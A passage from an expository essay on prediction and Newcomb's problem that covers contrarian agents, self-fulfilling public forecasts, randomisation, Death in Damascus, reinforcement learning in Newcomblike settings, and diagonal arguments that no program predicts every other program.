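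Nozick's version hides the forecast. The box is opaque, so the agent sees the same thing whether it is full or empty. The agent therefore cannot respond differently to the two cases, and the four policies reduce to two. But real forecasters often reveal what they expect by acting on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer looks at a driver's terrible record and refuses to cover him against collisions. The driver now knows, without being told, that the insurer expects him to crash, and he may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. A model with a hidden forecast leaves out this reaction, as well as people who can guess what others expect of them without any sign.

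A second possibility is to exclude contrarians and let Omega play only with agents for whom some announced forecast would come true. This isn't absurd, since Scriven grants that a compulsive person, or a rational and benevolent one, may be predictable even when they know the prediction. But the restriction also excludes bluffing, defiance and the careful driver. It also doesn't deal with the agent who one-boxes only if the box is full, for whom either forecast would come true.

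Omega needs some way to choose between those two forecasts, and the agent's policy does not supply one. Ismael describes an oracle with the same freedom, which displays its answers on a screen. It cannot correctly answer whether the answer it is about to display is "no", but if asked whether that answer is "yes", it is right whatever it displays, so it can pick the answer whose effects it prefers. Omega might likewise leave the box empty to save its million, or fill it out of kindness. The usual story gives Omega no preferences, so one has to add a tie-breaking rule, such as "fill the box if that forecast would come true".

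Finally, Omega could keep the original rule but make no forecast when none would come true. The transparent box still has to be either full or empty, so Omega needs a default. If the default is empty, the contrarian takes one box and gets nothing, as under Drescher's rule. Nozick's being uses the same default for agents it expects to choose at random. Omega never makes a false forecast, but only because it can decline to forecast in the hard cases. An insurer can't do this, because it must either cover the driver or not, and the driver will react to that decision whether or not the insurer calls it a forecast.

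By comparison, Drescher's rule doesn't exclude any agents or hide anything. The best repair depends on what Omega represents. If Omega represents someone who knows how the agent responds to different situations, Drescher's rule seems the most natural. If it represents someone who must say publicly what the agent will do next, none of the repairs keeps the feature that caused the trouble.

### Whether a contrarian is unpredictable in principle

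Hiding the prediction might not be enough if the agent can work it out. Scriven built his argument on this possibility. His predictor tries to infer the contrarian's choice from a body of information. The contrarian knows that information and has the time and ability to work out whatever follows from it before choosing.

Suppose the information is true and implies that the contrarian will choose a particular option. The contrarian works this out too, realises that the predictor expects that option, and chooses another. The information has then implied something false, which true information cannot do. Scriven concluded that the information implies no forecast. Secrecy therefore makes no difference, because the predictor has no forecast to hide. Even a predictor who knew everything about the contrarian could not derive one if the contrarian had the same knowledge.

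Scriven did not think this refuted determinism, if determinism means only that exact laws govern what happens. We might fully explain the contrarian's choice afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem that certain kinds of mathematical system leave some truth unprovable, however much we strengthen them. He also accepted that the argument fails if the contrarian is wrong about what the predictor knows.

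A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson argued that Scriven's proof relies on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations when they face each other. The predictor has to calculate enough to predict the contrarian, and the contrarian has to calculate enough to reproduce the predictor's result, but the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. (This is the David Lewis who compared Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma.)

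This can fail if, for example, each needs 10 percent more steps than the other takes. If the contrarian takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,100. But if the predictor takes 1,100, the contrarian needs 1,210. No pair of numbers satisfies both requirements, so at least one of them always runs out of time. If the contrarian runs out, it never learns the forecast and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor runs out, it has to guess.

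This leaves Scriven with a weaker result than he wanted, which was a contrarian whom no predictor could catch. For any given predictor there could be a contrarian who escapes it, but for any given contrarian there could also be a predictor who catches it. Lewis and Richardson considered giving Scriven his contrarian by letting it calculate for as long as it likes, but then the predictor may do the same. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make Scriven's premise true after all. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

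Their reply fits the usual picture of Omega well, because Omega is so much more capable than the agent that we can easily suppose Omega finishes its reasoning and the agent doesn't. But the reply depends on this inequality. An opaque box hides the forecast only from an agent who cannot work it out, and two people of similar intelligence, each trying to outguess the other, may not meet that condition.

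The reply does not help with the coloured-lights box, because there Omega has to announce its forecast. Ismael points out that the speed of calculation no longer matters. However much time and computing power Omega has, its announcement comes before the flash and is one of the flash's causes.

This can look paradoxical if the world is deterministic. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and the forces on it, and could calculate the entire future. Such an intellect ought to know which light the box will flash. But if it were part of the world and had to give the box its prediction, the prediction apparently could not be right.

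Ismael answers in part that determinism doesn't make such an intellect possible inside the universe. The laws of physics determine a future event only from the total state of the world at an earlier time, so however many facts a predictor has collected, something else might still interfere. Under special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so a signal that Omega could not have known about when it made its forecast can reach the agent a second before the choice. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone inside the universe could be guaranteed a perfect record. It matters little for a near-perfect Omega, because signals from distant parts of the universe rarely affect how many boxes a person takes.

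The rest of Ismael's answer is more relevant to prediction between people. If the agent will react to the forecast, Omega can't work out the act without knowing its own forecast, which in turn depends on the act. When a prediction disturbs what it predicts, she calls this an interference effect. Forecasters can ignore these effects when predicting the tides or an Oscar winner, but not easily in social life, where people care what others expect of them. Published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote, and investors trade on one another's predictions.

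Philosophers disagree about how much the puzzle shows. According to Ismael, Rummens and Cuypers (2010) used it to argue that people in a deterministic world still have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they are shown. They can act as predicted or refuse to, even though the past determines which they will do. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle shows only the obvious fact that one can't make a prediction and also act to disprove it, and has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right about announced forecasts. Omega may know exactly what the contrarian will do after any announcement, and its only limitation is that it can't make a true announcement. Scriven's version is less obvious because nobody in it announces anything, but Lewis and Richardson give a good reason to doubt its premise.

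### When a published forecast can come true

Economists had been worrying about a similar problem. People react to a published forecast, and their reaction makes it false. If the forecaster allows for the reaction and publishes a corrected forecast, people react to that one instead, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible.

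Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that the regress need not be fatal. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up the result in an equation. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) what happens once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

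R(P) = P.

A forecast that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because it remains true after everyone has reacted to it. At least one fixed point exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

The reason is easiest to see when the forecast is a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The difference R(P) − P is the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast. It can't be negative when the forecast is 0 percent, because the result can't be lower than that, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 100 percent, because the result can't be higher. A continuous quantity can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, and where the difference is zero the forecast is correct. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which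 extends this reasoning to forecasts of several numbers at once.

Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if the forecast were an even race, and loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50, because some supporters begin to feel sorry for the other side. Below 50 the effect runs the other way. Then

R(P) = 60 − 0.5(P − 50) = 85 − 0.5P.

In this example, publishing a forecast of P percent leads to a result of 85 − 0.5P percent, because voters react to the forecast. Publishing 60 leads to 55, publishing 55 leads to 57.5, and publishing 57.5 leads to 56.25. If the pollster keeps replacing the forecast with the latest result, the forecasts converge on the fixed point, where P = 85 − 0.5P, so P = 85/1.5, or about 56.7. If the pollster publishes that figure, the result will match the forecast even after voters react.

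A fixed point may exist even when step-by-step correction would never find it. If the candidate loses one and a half points for every point the published forecast is above 50, then R(P) = 135 − 1.5P as long as this lies between 0 and 100. Publishing 60 leads to 45, publishing 45 leads to 67.5, and publishing 67.5 leads to 33.75, so the corrections get larger each time. But a forecast of 54 would be correct, since 135 − 1.5 × 54 = 54. To find it, the pollster has to solve the equation, which requires knowing R in advance.

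This requires the forecaster to know a lot. Palacio-Vera points out that R depends on how far people believe the forecast, so each degree of belief has its own fixed point, and a forecaster may never find the right one. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that political scientists disagree about how strongly voters move towards the leading or trailing party after seeing a poll. Scriven adds that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing how people would have voted without the poll and how they react to it, neither of which the voters know. He thought that a single contrarian who could afford to repeat the poll could spoil an exact forecast.

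Scriven also gave a case in which no fixed point exists. Voters may care about who the forecast winner is and hardly at all about the margin. Suppose a candidate gets 52 percent if the forecast has him losing or tied, but that four points' worth of his supporters desert him if the forecast has him winning:

- R(P) = 52 if P is 50 or less
- R(P) = 48 if P is more than 50

The candidate gets 48 percent of the vote if the pollster forecasts a win, and 52 percent if the pollster forecasts a loss or a tie. No published figure can be correct, and the theorem doesn't apply because R jumps at 50. If a forecast win lost him only one point instead, he would get 51 percent, and a forecast of 51 would come true. The jump therefore rules out a correct forecast only when it is large enough to change the winner.

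Real support may not jump so sharply. Suppose instead that his support falls evenly from 52 to 48 percent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51. The reaction is now continuous, so the theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is exactly 50 percent. The pollster can publish that figure as a correct forecast, but it doesn't tell anyone who will win. Continuity is also an idealisation, since real vote shares change by one voter at a time, but the error is small in a large electorate.

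A correct public prediction can be harder to make about an economy than about an election. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied public predictions in a model of exchange under uncertainty, where a prediction has to be statistically correct. He found that such a prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 theorem shows that reactions to a forecast do not always make it wrong, but not that a correct public forecast is generally available.

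The theorem also explains why a crowd of contrarians can be easier to forecast publicly than a single contrarian. Suppose 1,000 drivers each avoid a road if the forecast share of drivers using it is above their personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If the forecast is P percent, about 100 − P percent of them take the road, so a forecast of 50 percent comes true. Each driver does the opposite of what they expect the others to do, but the total changes smoothly because they switch at different points. Palacio-Vera calls such people "hermits" and those who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, "trackers". In his model, where people revise their expectations after each mistake, a group with a significant proportion of hermits allows a correct public forecast whenever a correct private one is possible. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes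 the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even if a private one isn't, because the forecast brings about what it describes.

A single contrarian facing two boxes has no such middle ground, because it must take either one box or both. Its choice switches when the forecast changes. Omega could instead forecast a probability, and a forecast of one half might then be true, but only if the agent chose at random.

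## What must be stipulated when the agent randomises

If an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take one box or both, Omega cannot predict the choice unless it can predict the toss. Nozick stipulated in the first footnote of his paper that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it predicts that the agent will consciously randomise. His examples of randomising were tossing a coin and basing the choice on whether the next thing the agent happens to see is blue.

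### Nozick's clause

Without this clause the story is incomplete, because the rule for filling the box covers only agents whom Omega expects to take one box and agents whom it expects to take both. If Omega can't foresee a fair coin, it will also be wrong about half the people who toss one, whether or not it fills the box. The clause protects Omega's record by giving people a reason not to toss coins, though it doesn't make Omega any better at foreseeing them. A coin-tosser finds the second box empty and leaves with $500 on average, half what a two-boxer gets.

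Omega therefore has to detect an intention to randomise, though it needn't foresee the result. In the blue object case, a being that knew what the agent was about to see could work out her choice, but under the clause it would still leave the box empty, so the clause doesn't depend on physical chance. Because the clause covers only agents who "consciously" randomise, Omega needs another rule for an agent who wavers until some random event in her brain settles the matter, without ever intending to randomise.

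Omega may easily detect that an agent randomises if it can read the agent's code and find that the choice depends on a random-number generator. Detection is harder if Omega can only watch simulations of the agent. Suppose an agent takes one box with probability 0.999, and Omega runs 100 simulations, each with fresh randomness. The probability that all 100 take one box is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so Omega will usually mistake the agent for a firm one-boxer. If Omega does detect the randomising, the agent's expected winnings fall from about a million dollars to one dollar.

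### Four rules for the same coin

Let q be the probability that the agent takes only the second box. Omega could treat an agent who randomises in at least four ways:

- It could follow Nozick's clause and leave the box empty.
- It could foresee the coin, and fill the box exactly when the coin will tell the agent to take one box.
- It could run one simulation with fresh randomness and act on the result. The copy one-boxes with probability q, independently of the agent's own toss, so the box is full with probability q.
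- It could work out q and back the likelier choice, filling the box only if q is more than one half.

The agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q) whether Omega foresees the coin or runs a single simulation. If Omega foresees the coin, the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability q and $1,000 otherwise. If Omega runs a single simulation, the second box adds an expected $1,000,000q, and the first box adds $1,000 whenever the agent takes both, which happens with probability 1 − q.

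| What Omega does | Expected winnings | Probability that the forecast matches the choice | Winnings if q = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Nozick's clause | 1,000(1 − q) | 1 − q, if an empty box counts as a forecast of two-boxing | $490 |
| Foresees the coin | 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) | 1 | $510,490 |
| Runs one simulation | 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) | q² + (1 − q)² | $510,490 |
| Backs the likelier choice | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − q) if q is above one half, otherwise 1,000(1 − q) | The larger of q and 1 − q | $1,000,490 |

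The agent's average winnings therefore can't be used to tell how accurate Omega is. An agent who flips a fair coin wins $500,500 on average whether Omega is always right or right half the time, but the spread of outcomes differs. If Omega foresees the coin, the agent gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. If Omega instead runs a single simulation, all four outcomes in Newcomb's table are equally likely, including $1,001,000 and nothing.

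The two predictors also differ in what an agent who knows q can learn from the coin toss. If Omega foresees the coin, the agent can tell from the toss whether the box is full. If Omega ran a simulation instead, the agent learns nothing about the box from the toss, because the simulated copy had its own randomness. The contents then depend on the agent's policy, not the act. Each percentage point added to q still raises the expected winnings by $9,990, because it makes the copy more likely to one-box too. Against either predictor, the agent earns most by always one-boxing.

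A randomising agent can exploit an Omega that predicts the likelier choice. If the agent one-boxes with a probability q just over one half, it always finds the million and takes the extra thousand nearly half the time. Its expected winnings approach $1,000,500 as q falls towards one half, but at exactly one half the box is empty and they drop to $500. No policy is best, since for any q above one half a slightly smaller one pays more. The exploit works even though no predictor that knows q but can't foresee the coin can be more accurate than this Omega. Nozick's clause blocks the exploit, but it leaves an agent who one-boxes 99 times in 100 with less on average than one who always takes both boxes.

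### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem gives most agents little reason to be unpredictable, but someone hiding from an enemy has a strong one. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) gives the standard example, adapted from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

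In the decision problem *Death in Damascus*, a man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which Death draws up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and he assigns probability x to Death waiting in Damascus. His choice can't change the book, so under causal decision theory going to Aleppo is worth 10x and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − x).

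But x depends on what he expects himself to do. If he is about to leave for Aleppo, the book probably lists Aleppo, so staying looks better, but once he resolves to stay, leaving looks better. He is in much the same position as a contrarian agent, except that he has to guess the forecast. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a causal reasoner who avoids the loop by calculating only once. He normally has a 0.01 percent chance of going to Aleppo, so he concludes that Damascus is almost certainly fatal, and flees. He gets an answer quickly, but his decision to flee makes the probability he used obsolete.

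Many causal decision theorists would have the agent keep recalculating. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) illustrates the method with an agent who values her life at $1,000 and must pay $1 to flee to Aleppo from a Death who never errs. She starts out 90 percent sure that she will stay, which makes staying worth $100 and fleeing $899. This inclines her towards fleeing, which makes it likelier that Death is in Aleppo, so she recalculates. She stops when her probability of staying is 0.5005, because each option is then worth $499.50.

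Causal decision theorists disagree about what the traveller should do. Joyce permits either city, Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what she should believe, and William Harper thinks she should randomise with the probabilities she has reached. Randomising helps if Death can't foresee the result. He can't penalise it as the predictor does by leaving the box empty, because he must go to one of the two cities. If the traveller tosses a fair coin, she has an even chance of missing him whichever city he chooses.

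### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to causal decision theory in his article *Dicing with Death* (2014). The agent can pay a small fee to have a coin toss decide the city. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. People who choose a city for themselves almost always die, while half of those who buy the toss survive. Ahmed thinks buying the toss is plainly rational.

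Lu's *On Dicing with Death* works through Ahmed's calculation to show that a causal decision theorist can't agree that the coin toss is worth buying. Wherever Death is, the coin sends the agent to the other city half the time, so buying it is worth 5 − d. Going to Aleppo is worth 10x and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − x). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which is better than buying the toss. Soares and Levinstein consider this a counterexample to the usual versions of causal decision theory. A functional decision theorist would buy the toss, because Death's forecast depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's choice.

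One reply is that nobody should pay for randomness they can produce for free. Harper, who had worked with Gibbard on the original case, made mixed strategies central to his account in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*. On his view, an agent who ends deliberation evenly torn becomes a chance device and doesn't need to buy one. But Ahmed's example requires that Death can predict such an agent, which Harper assumed he can't. As Soares and Levinstein point out, a mental coin flip may seem random to the person making it and still be predictable to someone who knows her mind well enough.

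In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Wolfgang Schwarz supposes that a causal decision theorist ends up undecided and something unplanned breaks the tie. He then compares the average results according to whether Death can foresee the tie-break and the coin.

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
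| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection applies only when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. If Death can't foresee the tie-break, the causal decision theorist does better. An evidential decision theorist might answer that they too can then leave the matter to the tie-break, for free. But it isn't obvious that anyone can choose to be undecided.

Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends indecision in Ahmed's version. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee how the tie breaks, so any definite choice looks better than remaining undecided. But the definite choices are unstable too. An agent set on one city prefers the other, and an agent set on buying the toss would rather keep the fee and go straight to Aleppo. Schwarz suggests that the theory may have no answer here, or may need an extra rule for ranking unstable states. He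 considers ranking them by how good each state looks to an agent who is in it, which puts buying the toss first.

He also asks what happens if the agent must give up both arms to toss the coin. An evidential decision theorist who values survival enough would still do so. But an agent who is sure she will toss the coin has no reason to think that Death is in one city rather than the other, so she could go straight to Aleppo with an even chance of survival and keep her arms. This makes refusing the coin look less foolish, but Death would have foreseen that an agent who acts on that reasoning would go to Aleppo.

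Lu challenges the story itself, arguing that if deliberation ends in a tie, Death could learn only that it does so, even by simulating it perfectly. Records of past behaviour don't help much either, because nobody has a history of such meetings. This argument seems to treat what the agent can't predict as something nobody can predict. If the tie-break is a deterministic process in the agent's brain, Death could simulate that as well.

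Lu also compares two versions of a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of kicks. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads her muscles and face as she kicks, she should use the gadget, because it spoils the information he relies on. If he picks a side when she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget will scar her without helping her score, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper. But suppose that, with his eyes closed, he stops 99 percent of deliberate kicks and only half of randomised ones. Then kickers who use the gadget score 50 times as often. Anyone persuaded by such a difference in Newcomb's problem will be persuaded by it here, so the example is unlikely to change their minds. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists would fare badly against Death if they couldn't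 randomise without some drawback, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

### Learning when the environment reacts to one's policy

A learner could avoid these arguments by trying each option and keeping whichever brings the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies where this leads in reinforcement learning, the training of a program through rewards, when the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving seems to add little time. But once they learn that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes slower.

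The learners in the study are value-based, meaning that they estimate each action's payoff and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, the box is full with probability q, as with a single simulation. Bell and colleagues think this version suits AI better than the usual one, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone who knows its code may be able to predict its probabilities.

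They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it ever takes is a best action given how the environment reacts to the policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, which in practice requires it to keep trying every action. If some other action were better, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from the policy.

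In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Suppose a learner one-boxes with probability q and Omega cannot foresee the coin. With the standard payoffs, the learner finds that one-boxing pays $1,000,000q on average and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If the learner settles on one choice, it will therefore be two-boxing, which will earn it $1,000 a round, when a policy of one-boxing would have earned $1,000,000. If Omega foresaw the coin, the learner would find that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and would learn to one-box, even though the two predictors give the same expected winnings for every q.

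A learner that stops exploring has to meet only the weaker condition that the actions it still takes yield equal rewards. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing, so a learner that stopped trying two-boxing early enough might settle on one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's reaction to the policy is continuous. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem related to the one behind correct public forecasts. Continuity also guarantees a best policy, which the agent lacked against an Omega that predicts the likelier choice. But the learner may never reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate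 and explores at random on a shrinking share of rounds, so it never mixes evenly and can't settle on this policy. It may still spend half its time in each city in the long run, but a Death who knows its current policy can predict its choice nearly every time, because on any given day it is almost certain to choose one particular city.

Another type of learner, softmax, raises the probability of an action smoothly as its estimated value rises, and becomes less random over time. In simulations of a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, softmax learners reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if their randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often, and proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle.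 Their updates tend to push them away from the even mixture when they get close to it.

They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good. Their simulations support this, but they have no proof. In the simulations, the first type of learner kept switching between rock, paper and scissors, and stayed with each for longer and longer.

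These failures come from assigning values to single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies of learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners usually converge on the best of the policies they consider. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to one-box.

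## When two agents try to predict each other

In Death in Damascus, Death predicts where the traveller will go, while the traveller can only guess at the prediction. When people compete, though, each usually tries to predict the other. Each prediction then has to take the other into account, and sometimes no pair of predictions can both be right.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The standard example comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes leaves London by train with his enemy, Professor Moriarty, in pursuit. Holmes is heading for Dover, where he can cross to the continent, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill him.

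The economist Oskar Morgenstern used Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes in 1928, and again in 1935, to attack the assumption that people in an economy have perfect foresight. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees this, he will get off there too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern thought the chain of reasoning could end only when one of them made an arbitrary decision.

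A simpler game called matching pennies has the same structure. Two players, A and B, each lay down a penny showing heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match and B wins if they differ, so A is in Moriarty's position and B in Holmes's. Let a and b be their choices, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. If each foresees the other correctly and makes the best response, then

a = b and b = 1 − a.

Both equations hold only if a is 1/2, which is neither heads nor tails. Ismael's box with the coloured lights led to the same equation, but somebody had wired that box to contradict its forecast. Neither player here has a built-in tendency to contradict forecasts, but whichever pair of definite choices they make, one of them loses and would have chosen differently with a correct forecast.

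Knowing that the other player is rational doesn't help. A might play heads because he expects B to play heads. B would play heads if she expected him to play tails. He would play tails if he expected her to play tails, and she would play tails if she expected him to play heads, which restarts the chain. Game theorists call a choice rationalisable if an endless chain of beliefs like this supports it. In matching pennies both choices are rationalisable for both players, so neither player can rule out either of the other's choices.

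Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to the chase in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), as Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) recounts, and answered it with probabilities. They gave Moriarty these payoffs and assumed that Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains:

| | Holmes stays on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
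| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. He expects 100p − 50(1 − p) if Holmes goes to Dover and 100(1 − p) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when p is 0.6, and Holmes then can't gain by choosing one station over the other. By a similar calculation, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. The two men meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. (In the story Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past.)

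Each man can now predict the other correctly, in the sense that he knows the other's probabilities and has no reason to change his own. But Moriarty misses Holmes more than half the time. He also has no positive reason to go to Dover 60 percent of the time, because he expects a payoff of 40 from either station. Any other probability would suit him equally well as long as Holmes didn't find out.

### No program predicts every other program

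Holmes and Moriarty might fail to predict each other simply because they aren't clever enough, but for computer programs one can prove that the obstacle isn't a lack of cleverness.

Suppose somebody claims to have a program, P, that reads the code of any agent facing Newcomb's boxes and always outputs a correct forecast, either "one box" or "both boxes". We can write an agent, D, that works as follows:

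1. D contains a copy of P's code.
2. D writes out a copy of its own code.
3. D runs P on that copy and waits for the forecast.
4. If the forecast is "one box", D takes both. If it is "both boxes", D takes one.

Suppose a program P always finishes and forecasts which of two options any given agent will choose. We can build an agent D that runs P on D itself and then does the opposite of what P forecast, so P is wrong about D. Since we can do this for any such P, no program correctly predicts every agent. If we allow P to run forever on some agents, it can avoid a false forecast about D only by making no forecast, and then D never chooses either. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing used one to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

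Step 2 is possible even though D's code can't hold a full copy of itself alongside its other instructions. D only needs a text and an instruction to write that text out twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks. With the right text, the result is D's own code. Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Constraints in Games*, uses another method, in which a machine works through a list of all possible machines until it recognises itself.

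Rubinstein's machine is also harder to predict than D, which can defeat only the one predictor whose code it contains. His machine receives the code of whichever predictor it faces, works out what that predictor will forecast, and outputs something else, so no predictor is ever right about it. This looks like the universal contrarian that Scriven wanted and that Lewis and Richardson thought he had not established, but it needs the predictor's code and unlimited time.

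An opponent can defeat even a predictor that gives probabilities. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that for any rule that forecasts an opponent's next move as a probability, there is an opponent who always makes the move the rule rates less likely, so the rule never gives the actual move more than a 50 percent chance. If the rule gives a 40 percent chance of left, for example, this opponent goes left.

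One-way prediction is easy for a program with enough time. Rubinstein describes a machine that runs any opponent's code to find out what the opponent will do against it, and this works whenever that code finishes. When two such machines meet, each runs the other, which involves running a copy of itself running the other, and neither ever produces an answer.

The time limits on real programs don't remove the difficulty. The problem becomes the race between calculators that Lewis and Richardson described, in which whichever side is allowed more steps can win. If the agent and the predictor have the same limit, neither can finish running the other when the other uses its whole allowance.

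A shortcut, such as a proof of what D will do, doesn't settle the matter either. If P uses one to answer in a thousand steps, D needs only slightly more than a thousand to learn that answer. D has to wait for P to finish before contradicting it, but P can't be sure of D's choice until D has finished. One of them can succeed in a particular case, but no general method succeeds in both roles.

Koppl and Rosser (2002) apply a similar argument to economics in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*, whose title is a remark Moriarty makes to Holmes. They argue that no computer could perfectly forecast an economy whose members knew the computer's forecasting program. They conclude that economic order must come partly from something other than calculation.

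### Rational players as machines

In most of game theory, a rational player chooses a best response. The diagonal argument raises the question of whether any definite procedure could always find one. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, asked this about players who are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Each machine can read the other's full description. Binmore concluded that no such machine could be perfectly rational, because it would have to predict every possible opponent. Binmore (1988), the second part of the same work, explores what game theorists can still do with such players.

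Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even when it receives all the relevant information. The result also holds when all the machines are economic optimisers, so it doesn't depend on opponents designed to confuse. Anderlini's explanation was that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

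These conclusions depend on what a player does if its machine never stops calculating. Rubinstein supposes that each player has a default action, which it takes if its machine produces no valid choice. Whether a perfectly rational machine exists then depends on the game and these defaults.

He shows this with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go to the same place but disagree about which. Suppose both players go to the same default place if their machines don't finish. One player can then use a machine that runs the other's machine and copies its choice. If the other machine finishes, they go to the same place. If it doesn't, neither machine finishes, and both go to the default place. Copying is therefore the best response to any machine the other player has.

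The same construction works for one player in matching pennies. Suppose both players' default is heads. A, who wants to match, can use the copying machine to beat every machine B could use. If B's machine finishes, A copies its choice, and if it runs forever, both pennies show heads. B has no machine that always finds a best response, because none can beat A's. If the players had different defaults, B would have the advantage instead. In either case, only one player can be perfectly rational in this sense.

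This depends on unlimited time and on a rule about what happens after an endless calculation, so it has little practical value. Rubinstein doubts that such impossibility results are the best reason to study limited rationality. He thinks ordinary limits on time, memory and observation cause more interesting difficulties.

Even an agent with a complete description of its opponent's strategy may be unable to compute a best response. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, studied games that players repeat indefinitely, valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones. They proved that in many of these games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, there are strategies that a Turing machine can carry out but to which no Turing machine can carry out a best response.

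### The agent who can work out the forecast

Writers on Newcomb's problem usually assume that Omega is a stronger reasoner than the agent. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version, known among online decision theorists as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent is stronger. Omega can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough computing power to run Omega's entire calculation and learn the forecast before it chooses.

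Once the agent has calculated Omega's forecast, it knows what is in the second box. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast, so an agent that treats the result of its calculation as settled will take both.

Omega can foresee this without a simulation. It correctly forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't work out the forecast, and that Omega knew to be a one-boxer, would get $1 million, so the first agent's extra computing power has made it poorer.

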